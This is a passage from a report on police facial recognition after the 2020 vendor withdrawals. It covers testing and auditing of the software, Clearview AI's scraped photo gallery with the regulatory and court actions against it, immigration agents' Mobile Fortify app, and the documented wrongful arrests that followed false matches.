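Microsoft closed more of its service in June 2022. According to the Congressional Research Service, the features it retired or limited included estimates of sex, age and smiling, the three tasks on which Jaiswal and colleagues had compared the companies. Outsiders can no longer simply repeat *Gender Shades* on Microsoft's software. However, Microsoft said it retired the features because they were unreliable and open to misuse, which is close to what the researchers wanted.

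Amazon still rents Rekognition to the public, so anyone could repeat the ACLU's test. But they would be testing software that American police departments are not allowed to use for criminal investigations.

The remaining vendors mostly sell to agencies under contract, so researchers cannot simply sign up and pay for the access police get. The public learns about these systems' accuracy largely from NIST and from company announcements that pick out the categories in which the company did well. Clearview offered weaker evidence before it entered the NIST test. BuzzFeed News reported in 2020 that the company had told police it scored 100% in a 2019 test, in which a three-member panel it had convened searched its database for 834 federal and state legislators. Legislators' pictures are all over the internet, so nearly every search was for someone already in the database. The panel therefore learned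 little about how often the software returns the wrong person when the right one is missing, which was the error the ACLU had counted.

Outsiders can test specialist products when a public body arranges or agrees to it. The National Physical Laboratory could measure Cognitec's algorithm because the British government wanted it measured. In the United States, a 2012 study led by Brendan Klare, who later co-founded Rank One, found lower accuracy for women, Black people and adults under 30. It used photographs from the sheriff's office in Pinellas County, Florida, which had to agree to their use.

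The withdrawals removed the products that outsiders could test most easily from the police market. This was a loss, because Amazon and IBM had never entered the NIST test and the ACLU did not need Amazon's consent to run its own. But NIST's evidence was better. The ACLU ran 535 searches, at one setting, on a gallery of 25,000, while NIST ran hundreds of thousands and used the same procedure for every developer. A department that replaced Rekognition with NEC would have exchanged a product that anyone could test roughly for one that a federal laboratory had tested well. A department that switched to Clearview before November 2021 would have had a product that outsiders could not test and NIST had not tested.

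Only one department is known to have lost its software, so public knowledge of the systems American police actually used hardly changed in June 2020. The withdrawals did more to limit future testing by outsiders. If a product performs badly in ways that NIST does not measure, a campaigner can no longer find out for $12.33, and the vendor and its customers have little reason to check.

### Checking the searches as well as the software

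Even a perfect test of the software would not show how officers use it. Costanza-Chock, Harvey and colleagues (2022) write that audits of AI systems can in theory examine transparency, security, regulatory compliance, consent to the use of data and effects on vulnerable communities, as well as bias. An equivalent audit of police face searches would cover who searched, why, with what picture, and what happened afterwards.

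Washington County kept some of these records, and Biometric Update's figures for 2018 work out to about seven searches per officer. Officers depend heavily on training when they use a tool this rarely, but the sheriff's office told Gizmodo that Amazon had not trained the county's investigators directly. An analyst in neighbouring Clackamas County wrote that Rekognition's documentation was "very lacking or wrong".

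Florida's shared system is far larger. The Pinellas County sheriff runs the Face Analysis Comparison and Examination System (FACES) and lets other agencies search it. In 2022 it held 38.5 million images and was open to at least 196 agencies, according to the complaint in *Dillon v. City of Jacksonville Beach* (2026), a lawsuit by a man police arrested after a FACES search. Those agencies run more than 8,000 searches a month.

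Robert Dillon's lawyers allege that the sheriff's office does no internal audits of the system's accuracy or of how its partner agencies use it. They plead this "upon information and belief", which means they do not yet have proof. The allegation fits what the sheriff, Bob Gualtieri, said years earlier, when Georgetown researchers asked him for a 2016 study of police face recognition whether his office audited searches for misuse. He replied that it did not really do so. Georgetown found 52 agencies that had used the technology. Nine of them said they logged and audited searches, and only the Michigan State Police could document a working audit system.

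The number of FACES searches does not excuse a failure to audit them, since an auditor who read one in a hundred would have about 80 a month, or four per working day. The harder problem is finding a rule to check the searches against. According to the complaint, the FACES training materials leave the decision about a match to the user and set no numerical standard for the quality of a probe image. Jacksonville Beach's written policy calls results investigative leads but does not say what evidence an officer must find before asking for a warrant. An officer could do almost nothing to check a match and still pass an audit under that policy.

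Federal agencies had similar gaps. GAO had found that almost none of them knew which outside systems their staff were using, so nobody could audit those searches. In 2023 GAO found that all seven of the Justice and Homeland Security law enforcement agencies it reviewed had started using outside face search services without requiring any training. Their staff ran about 60,000 searches while no training was required.

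A useful log would record the probe image, the reason for the search, the candidate list, the officer's choice and the outcome of the case. Police could also test their reviewers by slipping in probe images of people they know are not in the gallery and counting how often a reviewer picks a face anyway. Dillon's lawyers cite simulated tasks in which even professional facial examiners were wrong about 30% of the time.

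All of these audits depend on the agency, which holds the gallery, the logs and the personnel files. When IBM and Microsoft withdrew, they had no known American police searches to audit. Amazon had Washington County's searches, but it had not used its position to insist on a match threshold, so its withdrawal did little to weaken testing.

### When a good score becomes a defence

Raji, Buolamwini and Gebru had done more than almost anyone to show that public testing changes products, and they were among the first to explain how it can do harm. In 2020 Raji and colleagues objected to bills in Congress and the states that treated NIST's results and *Gender Shades* as a way of certifying face software as safe. A company can tune its product to the test, as the age results suggested. It can also perfect a feature that should not exist, such as gender classification, which they argued harms transgender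 and non-binary people even when it works.

Testing for bias also requires photographs of the people it is meant to protect. The people in IBM's Flickr photographs had not agreed to take part. Raji and colleagues admitted a similar problem in their own celebrity collection. They had few Black celebrities to draw on, so a picture of one was twice as likely to be in the test as a picture of a white celebrity.

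They concluded that an audit can be grounds for stopping a system but can never, by itself, justify using one. This is sound for police searches, because a vendor with an excellent NIST score may still be supplying a department that searches blurred stills, keeps no log and arrests the first person on the list.

One argument for audits is that without them critics would have had much less evidence. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls outside audits pivotal in galvanizing advocacy. One of its examples is Evani Radiya-Dixit's 2022 study of live face recognition in London, which assessed how police used the technology, so an audit can question the use itself as well as test the software. Jaiswal and colleagues count IBM's decision to stop developing face recognition among the good effects of such studies. If they are right, audits helped cause one of the withdrawals.

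Neither argument settles who has to act when a system fails. The British police chiefs had a government laboratory's figures when they abandoned the higher threshold. Amazon kept offering Rekognition to police for almost two years after the ACLU published its results, and Washington County kept searching without a threshold. Neither the ACLU nor the MIT researchers could make either of them stop.

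## Whose photographs police can search

Accuracy tests don't measure how much privacy people lose when police search their photographs, and most of those people are not suspects in anything. The loss depends on where the photographs came from. The three companies that withdrew in June 2020 supplied no photographs to police. Washington County's deputies, for example, had loaded their own booking photographs into Amazon's software. Clearview AI does supply photographs, and its collection grew from about 3 billion images in 2020 to more than 70 billion in 2026. Privacy protection weakened more than any other safeguard over those years, but there is little sign that the withdrawals caused this.

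### Two kinds of gallery

Most police systems search photographs that a public body took for another purpose, such as booking someone into jail or issuing a driving licence. Few of the people pictured agreed to police searches, and photographs of people who were never charged may stay in the database for years. But a legislature can decide which photographs police may search, and people can usually work out whether theirs is likely to be included.

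Clearview supplies its own gallery of photographs for police to search. Iyer (2026) describes how the software works in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)*, a judgment of the province's Court of Appeal. It crawls public websites such as YouTube, Instagram and Facebook, copies the faces it finds along with each page's title, link and description, and makes a template of each face. Clearview stores all of this indefinitely, and its crawler collects faces regardless of where people live. An officer's search returns the matching pictures, with links to the pages they came from.

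A search of booking photographs gives the officer a name and a record, while a Clearview search gives web pages from which the officer has to work out who the person is. Hamilton (2026) points out in *In re Clearview AI*, a federal appeals court opinion, that those pages may also reveal the person's friends, politics and religion.

| | Agency's own gallery | Clearview's gallery |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Amazon and Microsoft; NEC, Idemia, Cognitec, Rank One, DataWorks Plus | Clearview AI |
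| Photographs | Bookings, driving licences, visas, border crossings | Public web pages and social media |
| Size | 38.5 million images in Florida's FACES system | More than 70 billion images |
| What a match leads to | An official record with a name | Links to web pages |
| Who can remove a picture | The agency, a legislature or a court | Clearview, or a court with power over it |

IBM's Flickr photographs also came from the internet, but they were training material, so no officer could look up a suspect in them.

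Apart from Clearview, the main remaining vendors sell the same kind of system that Amazon sold. A department that moved from Rekognition to NEC or Idemia could have searched the same booking photographs as before. Only a move to Clearview would have let it search photographs of millions of people who had never dealt with the police.

### From 3 billion images to 70 billion

| Date | Images in Clearview's gallery |
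|---|---|
| June 2020 | 3 billion |
| October 2021 | More than 10 billion |
| October 2022 | About 20 billion |
| 2023 | 30 billion |
| September 2024 | More than 50 billion |
| October 2025 | More than 60 billion |
| October 2026 | More than 70 billion |

The Local's *France slaps fine on face recognition firm Clearview AI* gives the 2022 figure, and the 2023 figure is from an Australian tribunal that Iyer cites. Fortune (2024) took the next figure from Clearview's website, and Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) gives the figure of 60 billion. Most or all of these numbers probably came from Clearview, which advertises the size of its gallery, and no outsider has published a count.

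Seventy billion images is more than eight for every person alive, and about 1,800 times the size of FACES. People who post often, or whose friends do, will have far more, and some will have none. The gallery has grown by an average of 10 to 11 billion images a year. Growth was slowest in the first 16 months after the withdrawals, but that is weak evidence of police demand, because a scraped gallery can grow without new customers as long as the company can pay for storage.

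To try to stop the scraping, Google, YouTube, Facebook and Venmo, which hosted the pictures, sent Clearview cease-and-desist letters in February 2020, four months before IBM, Amazon and Microsoft withdrew. Clearview's chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, replied that the First Amendment gave him a right to public information, and the gallery kept growing. In September 2026 *Wired* reported that Clearview was testing an AI tool that would let police search online for details of a person's life, automating what officers now do by following the links.

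### Fines that nobody collected

European regulators had the clearest legal case. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, requires companies to have a legal basis for handling personal data and protects biometric data more strictly. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* summarizes the Dutch regulator's findings. The regulator found that Clearview had no legal basis for processing the faces of people in the Netherlands and had not told them that it was doing so. Clearview had also ignored two people who asked to see their data and had appointed no representative in the EU.

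| Country | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | October 2022, April 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million for not complying |
| Netherlands | May 2024, announced in September | €30.5 million, with four orders backed by further penalties |
| United Kingdom | May 2022 | £7.5 million, still under appeal |

The four EU countries' penalties total €95.7 million, more than six times Clearview's annual recurring revenue in early 2025. CADE Project's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping* reports that the company has not paid. Clearview has not challenged the EU decisions, according to noyb, the Austrian privacy group that filed the complaint.

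According to SecurityWeek, Ton-That said that Clearview had no clients or premises in France and that EU privacy law did not apply to it. A regulator needs help from American authorities to collect a fine from a company with no European office, staff or bank account. In April 2025, three years after the Italian fine, an Italian commissioner said he was working with US authorities just to notify Clearview of it, according to Biometric Update.

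The regulators did make it hard for Clearview to do business in Europe. The Dutch authority banned the use of Clearview's service in the Netherlands and warned that companies working with it risked large fines. France had also ordered Clearview to delete the data of people in France, but the company sent no proof that it had done so. As far as anyone outside the company knows, American police can still search photographs of people in France.

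Noyb tried a different approach in October 2025, filing a criminal complaint against Clearview with Austrian prosecutors. Austria punishes some data protection offences as crimes, so its prosecutors could pursue Clearview's executives personally. Noyb suggests the executives would be at particular risk if they travelled to Europe.

### Courts in Britain and Canada

Britain is the only European country where Clearview challenged a regulator's decision. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined the company in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. A tribunal overturned the fine and the order in October 2023 because it found that the ICO had no jurisdiction over a company serving foreign governments' law enforcement. The ICO objected that the ruling gave private contractors the immunity of the states they worked for. Clearview answered that only 20% of its clients were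 private contractors.

The ICO mostly won the appeal. In *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc* (2025), three Upper Tribunal judges ruled on the reach of British and EU data protection law. According to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025), they held that Clearview's work relates to monitoring the behaviour of UK residents and that selling to foreign police does not put it beyond the law. They sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine itself was justified, but in December 2025 Clearview obtained permission to take the question of jurisdiction to the Court of Appeal. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that in October 2026 Clearview was still disputing that it monitors anyone and arguing that an order to delete data could end its business.

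Canada's privacy commissioners began a joint investigation in early 2020, and Clearview left the country that July. In February 2021 the commissioners found that the company had broken the law in all the jurisdictions concerned, and told it to stop collecting Canadians' faces and delete those it had. Clearview replied that this was impossible. When British Columbia's commissioner pointed out that it had agreed to similar measures for residents of Illinois, the company said it could not do the same for British Columbia and gave no reason. This weakens its claim in Britain too. Finding every British face would be hard with a crawler that ignores location, but in Illinois Clearview accepted an imperfect filter instead of shutting down.

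British Columbia's commissioner then made a binding order that Clearview use its best efforts. Iyer and two colleagues upheld the order in February 2026. They rejected the argument that a company can escape a province's privacy law by no longer selling there, because Clearview was still collecting images of people's faces in the province. In April, Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada to hear an appeal. The court had not decided by early June, according to its docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

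Clearview did better in Alberta, where a judge ruled in May 2025 that the province could limit the company's scraping in some circumstances, but that parts of the privacy law violated the constitutional guarantee of free expression (McCarthy Tétrault, 2025). The judge's concern extended beyond Clearview because search engines also gather personal information from public pages. When the Ontario Bar Association compared the three cases, the third, in Québec, had not produced a ruling on the merits.

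### What the Illinois settlements restrict

The most effective limit on Clearview came from a state law. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) requires private companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints, and lets individuals sue. The ACLU sued Clearview under the act in May 2020, and the parties settled on 11 May 2022. Clearview accepted a permanent nationwide ban on giving private parties access to its database except in compliance with BIPA. It also had to let Illinois residents opt out of searches. According to the ACLU, the settlement barred sales to anyone in Illinois, including state and local police, for five years, and ended free trials for individual officers whose departments did not know about them.

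Shops and banks were among Clearview's early users, and Macy's was a defendant in a related case. Since the settlement, at the latest, Clearview's customers have been government agencies and their contractors. The settlement therefore protects Americans from being identified by shops, but it doesn't stop police outside Illinois from searching for them. Illinois residents also got the right to opt out, which people in most other states don't have.

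A proposed settlement of a separate class action, which combined eleven cases from several states, would have added no restrictions. It would have given the class the value of a 23% stake in Clearview, payable if the company went public or was sold. Illinois members would have received ten shares of the payout each, members in California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. The settlement used a stake because Clearview could not afford a large cash payment, but this would have given people who objected to being in its gallery a financial interest in its success. Biometric Update reported that twenty-three state attorneys general opposed the deal.

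The appeals court threw out the settlement on 13 July 2026 because nobody had represented the members who stood to get a single share. The judges did not object to the lack of limits on Clearview's business. Judge Hamilton wrote that the company was unlikely to agree to a deal that "surrendered its business model" and that a trial might have used up its money before it paid anyone. The parties have to negotiate again, but the new deal does not have to protect the people in the gallery.

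Clearview itself prompted all of these legal challenges. The *New York Times* exposed the company in January 2020, and the Canadian investigation and the first American lawsuits followed within months. The ACLU sued before any company withdrew in response to George Floyd's death.

### Mobile Fortify

A government-held gallery can also become much more intrusive without anyone scraping the internet. Mobile Fortify, the phone app that immigration agents use to identify people in the street, uses NEC's matching software to search the government's own photographs. 404 Media, which obtained internal emails and documents about the app in 2025, reported that the app draws on about 200 million images and uses the border agency's Traveler Verification Service.

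That service was built for airports. The Congressional Research Service describes it as a partnership between federal agencies, airlines and airports that compares a live picture of a traveller with existing images such as passport photographs. Travellers who want a "curb-to-gate" trip without showing documents can opt in to a programme that uses it.

According to the Homeland Security document that 404 Media published, agents using Mobile Fortify do not let people decline the scan, and the department keeps the new photographs for 15 years, including those of US citizens. Someone who gave the government a photograph for a passport may be identified from it on the street.

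The 15-year retention period is shorter than Clearview's, which is indefinite, and a government gallery is much smaller than one scraped from the internet. But people can sue Clearview under BIPA, an Illinois law that covers private companies and not federal agencies. Only Congress, a federal court or the department itself could shorten the retention period or let people refuse.

NEC was among the leaders in the NIST test, so none of this depended on a careless vendor. Good software gave the agents a more reliable way to identify people who had not agreed to a search.

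### The case for a larger gallery

The best argument for Clearview is that police cannot find some people any other way, and abused children are the clearest example. A child has no booking photograph or driving licence, but may appear in a relative's pictures or on a school's web page.

In Operation Renewed Hope, which began on 17 July 2023, Homeland Security investigators re-examined seized images of child abuse to look for unidentified victims. They used Clearview along with other techniques and sent leads to their field offices and 25 partner countries. Three weeks later they announced 311 probable identifications, which other officers still had to confirm. The department did not publish how many came from Clearview, but if only a tenth were due to Clearview's gallery, about 30 children might have been found who would otherwise have stayed unknown.

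Defendants can also benefit. Lawyers in a Florida case used Clearview to find a witness, and the court dismissed a vehicular homicide charge against their client. According to the Dutch regulator's decision, Clearview offered its service to public defenders as well as police.

Another argument for a gallery drawn from the whole internet is fairness, because it should spread the risk of a false match more widely where booking photographs over-represent Black people. This is plausible, but nobody outside Clearview has measured whose faces are in its gallery, and the gallery spreads the risk by adding people who faced none before.

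Supporters and critics could agree on a rule that allowed searches of scraped photographs only for crimes as serious as child abuse. Amazon made a similar exception in 2020 for organisations that look for trafficked and missing children. The gallery would still have to hold everyone's pictures, because nobody can tell in advance which children investigators will need to find.

Use has also spread well beyond those crimes, as the immigration contracts and the Dallas proposal on package theft show. In 2026 Homeland Security reportedly used Clearview to compile photo dossiers of activists who opposed its immigration policy. If that is right, the searches may have been accurate, and the harm came from the size of the gallery and how freely the department could search it.

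### Whether the withdrawals helped Clearview

No public record shows a department turning to Clearview after losing Rekognition, though one could have. Washington County, the only agency known to have lost its software, seems to have stopped running facial recognition searches. Hundreds of American agencies were already using Clearview months before the withdrawals.

Miami police arrested a woman after a Clearview search. She had attended a demonstration over George Floyd's death on 30 May 2020, eleven days before Amazon's announcement. The arrest report mentioned only "investigative means", and her lawyer learned about the software from a local television station. Ton-That said police had used it to investigate a crime, not for surveillance. Reporters who found no such arrests that June were looking at records that did not mention the searches.

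Amazon's and Clearview's products also did different jobs, and price is very unlikely to have drawn customers from Amazon to Clearview. Clearview reportedly charged about a tenth of its competitors' prices in 2020, but Washington County was paying Amazon only $7 a month.

It is less clear whether the withdrawals helped Clearview raise money. The company raised about $8.6 million in 2020 and $30 million in 2021. Investors may have thought that the departure of three famous companies left an opening, though none is known to have said so. Over the same period, Clearview also left Canada and had to defend itself in several other countries.

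Amazon's absence is more likely to have mattered for systems like Mobile Fortify, where the agency has the photographs and needs only the matching software. Amazon could have offered the same service as NEC, but there is no record that it competed for the work. If Amazon had won the contract, agents would have searched the same government photographs, and the department would still have decided how long to keep new photographs.

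## What the wrongful arrests show

American police have arrested at least 17 people since 2019 after false facial recognition matches. Nobody has traced any of these arrests to software from IBM, Amazon or Microsoft, or to a product that police bought to replace it. Nearly all involved officers who broke the rules for using a match or had hardly any rules to follow.

### The known cases

Most counts of the wrongful arrests rely on the ACLU. In April 2026 Yu and Wessler, two of its lawyers, listed 14 people who had been wrongfully arrested, three before June 2020 and eleven afterwards. By June 2026 the ACLU counted 15, after reporters found that the Jacksonville sheriff's office had jailed Jalil Richardson, a North Carolina man, over a car theft in Florida.

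Two more cases have come to light since. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the case after he showed he had not been at the bank. In Jacksonville, a deputy arrested a father of two, whom the *Florida Trib* calls Nick, for soliciting a child online. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the deputy relied on facial recognition software instead of fully investigating.

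| Person and place | Arrest (and search, where dated) | Became public | System | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks, New Jersey | February 2019 | December 2020 | Not named | Ten days in jail |
| Michael Oliver, Detroit | July 2019 | July 2020 | Detroit's supplier was DataWorks Plus | Three days in custody; charges dropped |
| Robert Williams, Detroit | January 2020 (search March 2019) | June 2020 | State police system: DataWorks Plus, NEC, Rank One | About 30 hours in custody; charges dropped |
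| Kimberlee Williams, Oklahoma, on Maryland warrants | June 2021 | April 2026 | Unknown | Six months in jail; charges dropped |
| Christopher Gatlin, St. Louis | August 2021 | January 2025 | Not named | Took more than two years to clear his name |
| Alonzo Sawyer, Maryland | March 2022 | February 2023 | Not named | Charges dropped |
| Randal Quran Reid, Georgia, on a Louisiana warrant | November 2022 | January 2023 | Clearview AI, by press accounts | Nearly a week in jail; $200,000 settlement |
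| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | February 2023 | August 2023 | Probably DataWorks Plus | Charges dropped |
| Jason Killinger, Reno | September 2023 | By April 2026 | A casino's own cameras | Arrested despite showing identification |
| Robert Dillon, Florida | August 2024 (search December 2023) | By April 2026 | Disputed; possibly Florida's FACES | A night in jail; charges dropped |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez, Phoenix | October 2024 | January 2026 | Not named | Not stated |
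| Alain Vizcay Osorio, Kentucky | 2024 | By November 2026 | Not named | Charges dropped |
| Trevis Williams, New York | April 2025 | August 2025 | Not named | Charges dropped |
| Angela Lipps, Tennessee, on a North Dakota warrant | July 2025 | March 2026 | Not named | Six months in jail |
| Beau Burgess, Orlando | August 2025 | February 2026 | Probably FACES | Not stated |
| Jalil Richardson, North Carolina, for Jacksonville | After April 2025 | June 2026 | Not named | Nearly three months in jail; charges dropped |
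| "Nick", Jacksonville | Not stated | September 2026 | Not named | Lost $45,000 |

The supplier is reasonably clear in only four cases, and in each it was a vendor that did not withdraw. Three are from Detroit, which had chosen DataWorks Plus by 2017. In the fourth, Reid's, the Louisiana sheriff's office that wanted him had first signed a contract with Clearview in 2019, the *New York Times* reported in 2023. Both agencies had therefore picked their suppliers before any company withdrew. Jacksonville detectives were already searching Florida's system in 2015, when they arrested Willie Lynch over a $50 drug sale.

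In some cases the software may never be identified. Kimberlee Williams became a suspect after a bank investigator sent a security camera image to Crimedex, an email list of police and private investigators. Somebody on the list ran the image through facial recognition and sent back her name. The frauds happened in December 2019 and January 2020, so that search may have come before the withdrawals, although the arrest came a year after them. In Reno, a casino's own camera system flagged a visitor as a trespasser and the casino called the police, according to The Civil Rights Lawyer's *Wrong Woman Jailed 13 Days For Triple Fatal Crash*. Amazon's pause covered only police departments, so a casino could still have rented Rekognition.

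### Robert Williams

In October 2018 someone stole five watches, worth about $3,800, from a Shinola shop in Detroit. Kashmir Hill described the investigation in the *New York Times* in June 2020. An examiner at the Michigan State Police compared a still from the shop's security video with a gallery of 49 million photographs. The search returned an old driving licence picture of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a suburb. The report that went to Detroit police was marked in capital letters as not a positive identification and not probable cause for an arrest.

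Detroit police put Williams's picture in a lineup of six and showed it to an employee of the shop's loss prevention contractor. She had seen the theft only on video, and she picked Williams.

Police arrested Williams in January 2020 outside his house, in front of his wife and daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. When detectives showed him the still, he held it next to his face to show them the difference. One of them concluded that the computer must have got it wrong, but Williams stayed in custody until that evening.

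NEC, whose algorithm was one of two in the state system, ranked at the top of the NIST test in 2019, but that did little to help him. The written warning to seek independent evidence was at least as clear as anything in Amazon's service terms, and detectives treated the lineup as that evidence.

### Robert Dillon

Robert Dillon's lawyers give his side of the story in ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026) and ACLU's revised *First Amended Complaint* (2026). No court has ruled on their account, but much of it comes from police notes and reports.

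On the night of 2 November 2023 a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach asked a girl under twelve whether she wanted to leave with him. The next day an officer used his phone to photograph the security footage on a computer screen. The face in the pictures was partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator that the man was a regular customer.

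The investigator sent pictures to neighbouring agencies, and a sergeant at the Jacksonville sheriff's office ran them through facial recognition. On 15 December the sergeant reported that Dillon, a crab fisherman who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers, was "a 93% match on facial features". The original complaint identified the system as FACES. The amended complaint no longer identifies the system, and it drops the sheriff who runs FACES from the suit.

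A score of 93% does not mean a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. The lawyers say the sergeant did not pass on how many other faces the search returned or their scores. If the second face had scored 92%, the investigator would have had almost as much reason to suspect someone else. The score is below the 99% that Amazon recommended to police, but scores from different companies' systems are not comparable.

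The investigator phoned Dillon the same afternoon. Dillon said he had never been to Jacksonville Beach, apart from passing the motorway exit, and described a scar running from his hairline to his nose. He remembers the officer replying that he was convinced it was Dillon. Dillon then rang the Jacksonville Beach police, and the person who answered told him the earlier call sounded like a scam.

On 10 January 2024 an officer showed the restaurant manager six photographs, one at a time and then all together. She wrote that she was "100% percent sure" about Dillon's. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl. On 12 January an analyst reported that number plate readers had not recorded either of Dillon's vehicles anywhere in the county around the day of the crime.

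The case then sat for six months. On 31 July the investigator applied for a warrant. According to the lawyers, he left out the phone call, the plate search, the distance to Dillon's home and the manager's remark about a regular customer. He included the 93% match and the manager's choice, which a judge could easily have taken for two separate pieces of evidence.

A deputy arrested Dillon at home on 26 August. He spent the night in jail and raised bail by borrowing money and pledging the title to his truck. Prosecutors dropped the charges 59 days after the arrest. He could not work for about a month and fell behind on his rent. His photographs are still in the database, and a search of it had already made him a suspect in an unrelated bar fight in 2023.

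### How a lookalike becomes a suspect

When the culprit is not in the gallery, the person at the top of the candidate list is an innocent lookalike. Police then put that person's photograph in a lineup with photographs of fillers, other people chosen because they resemble the suspect. Dillon's lawyers point out that the fillers are matched to the lookalike rather than to the culprit, so the lookalike is likely to be the closest of the six to the face the witness remembers.

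Some invented numbers show how much evidence this destroys. Suppose the software's candidate has an even chance of being guilty, and a witness who sees the real culprit in a lineup picks him 60% of the time. If the witness would pick an ordinary innocent suspect 10% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt from 50% to about 86%:

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) = 0.86

If an innocent suspect would be a lookalike whom the witness picks 50% of the time, the chance that a suspect she picks is guilty is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. The witness has told the police almost nothing new, though she may be equally confident in both cases.

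At least seven of the 14 people on the April list went through such a lineup, and adding Richardson makes it at least eight of 15. In other cases, including Kimberlee Williams's, an officer simply compared the two pictures, which is not an independent check either if the officer knows what the software suggested.

Police could still have caught most of these mistakes, because other evidence suggested they had the wrong person. Unlike the suspects, Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms and Porcha Woodruff was eight months pregnant. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. Police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks without waiting for fingerprint and DNA results that would have pointed to someone else. The distance alone should have alerted police in the case of Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee who was wanted in North Dakota. TechSpot's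 *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that US marshals arrested her at gunpoint while she was looking after four small children.

Two simple rules would do more than better software to prevent arrests like these. Police would have to tell the judge how they found the suspect, and they would need some evidence that doesn't depend on his appearance. Detroit and Indiana now bar arrests that rest only on a facial recognition match and a lineup.

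### Police who skipped their own rules

The best evidence that these cases are part of a wider habit is a *Washington Post* investigation from January 2025. Its reporters reviewed documents from 23 police departments that kept detailed records of their face searches. Fifteen of them, in 12 states, had arrested people after a software match with no independent evidence connecting them to the crime. In most cases this broke the department's own policy. One police report called an uncorroborated result a "100% match".

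Fifteen out of 23 is a high proportion, but it is not a national estimate, because departments that keep detailed records may be more careful than the rest or may search more often. An arrest without corroboration can also be an arrest of the right person. But the investigation establishes that written policies often failed to control what officers did. This matters for judging the withdrawals because a supplier's contract terms are also written rules.

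Jacksonville Beach also had a policy, under which officers were to rely on the agency's own identification and not solely on the software's results. Dillon's lawyers argue that an officer could read this as permission to do what the investigator did, since a lineup looks like the agency's own identification. Osorio went to jail even though, according to his complaint, Florence police had a similar rule.

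Officers seem to face few consequences for ignoring such rules. The prosecutors' office in Jacksonville keeps a list of officers whose testimony may be unreliable, and the deputy who arrested Nick is not on it. A spokesman told Webster-Bass that officers generally go on the list for dishonesty or an arrest, "not for mistakes". Jacksonville Beach promoted Dillon's investigator less than six weeks after prosecutors dropped the charges. The Jacksonville sheriff, whose office had run the search, said that if an officer offered him a match as probable cause, "I would probably kick you out of my office."

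The *Post* counted eight wrongful arrests at the time, including that of Jason Vernau, who is not on the ACLU's list. According to the newspaper, he had been at a Miami bank on legitimate business and police mistook him for a fraudster. It reported that the software had recognised him correctly in the bank's footage, so no accuracy test would have prevented the arrest.

### Why the count cannot measure the withdrawals

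Police made three known wrongful arrests before June 2020 and at least 13 since, but whether this shows a deterioration depends heavily on when the count starts. If it starts with the first known arrest, in February 2019, police made a little over two a year before the withdrawals and about two a year afterwards. If it starts in January 2016, when many departments already had access to the technology, the earlier rate drops to about 0.7 a year, and the rate appears to triple after the withdrawals.

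Cases also surface late. For the 12 people on the April list for whom the ACLU gives dates of both arrest and first publicity, the median delay was between nine and ten months. Gatlin's case took more than three years to become public, and Kimberlee Williams's took almost five. At least six of the 17 cases became public only in 2026. When Amazon announced its pause on 10 June 2020, no cases had been reported, because Robert Williams's story did not appear until two weeks later. The totals for 2024 and 2025 will probably rise.

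Many cases will never become known, because a defendant first has to learn that police used the software. In 2024, reporters at the *Post* found that when Miami police made arrests after face searches, they told fewer than 7% of the people arrested about the technology. Maryland police did not tell the court that the lead on Kimberlee Williams came from facial recognition. People also tend to be added to the list after the case against them fails, so someone who pleaded guilty to get out of jail would probably be missing from it. Lynch is missing too, though nobody has established whether he was innocent. He said the match was false, but the court denied him the records he wanted for his defence, and a jury convicted him.

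Publicity affects where cases turn up. Detroit and Jacksonville each account for three of the 17 cases. Their police may be unusually careless, but one scandal also brings in lawyers and reporters who know what to look for in the next case. Action News Jax reports that Jacksonville prosecutors had identified two such cases, Dillon's and Richardson's, and the *Florida Trib* has since found Nick's.

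Yu and Wessler write that most of the people wrongly arrested have been Black. This could reflect the higher false match rates for Black faces in NIST's data, but it could also reflect the make-up of booking galleries or the location of the cases, three of which come from Detroit, a mostly Black city. The list has too few cases to separate these causes.

No one knows how many searches police run. The total run through Clearview doubled in about a year. If wrongful arrests had risen by half over the same period, each new search would have been less likely to lead to one than earlier searches.

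### The case that police make

Police say the critics count only the failures. Facial recognition contributed to 2,878 arrests in New York in its first five years there. In 2019, by its own count, the department received 9,850 requests for searches and found 2,510 possible matches, including in 68 murders and 66 rapes. For years the department said it knew of no false arrest in the city that had followed a match. According to the *Post*, Miami police ran 2,500 searches over about four years, in investigations that led to at least 186 arrests and more than 50 convictions.

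Seventeen mistakes nationwide look like very few compared with numbers like these. If 1% of New York's 2,878 arrests had been wrong, there would have been about 29 wrongful arrests, and none is publicly known from those years. Detectives also made mistakes before they had the software, when they showed witnesses books of mugshots. A fair test would compare the software with those older methods. Some of the 17 people might have been at less risk from a face search than from a witness looking through photos of hundreds of strangers.

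The figures don't support so strong a conclusion, though. An arrest after a match does not show that the match was right, or that police would have failed without it. In Miami about one search in 13 led to an arrest, and roughly a quarter of the arrests had ended in a known conviction, though some cases may still have been open. New York's claim of a clean record held until the arrest of Trevis Williams, and it depended on how well the police department looked for its own mistakes.

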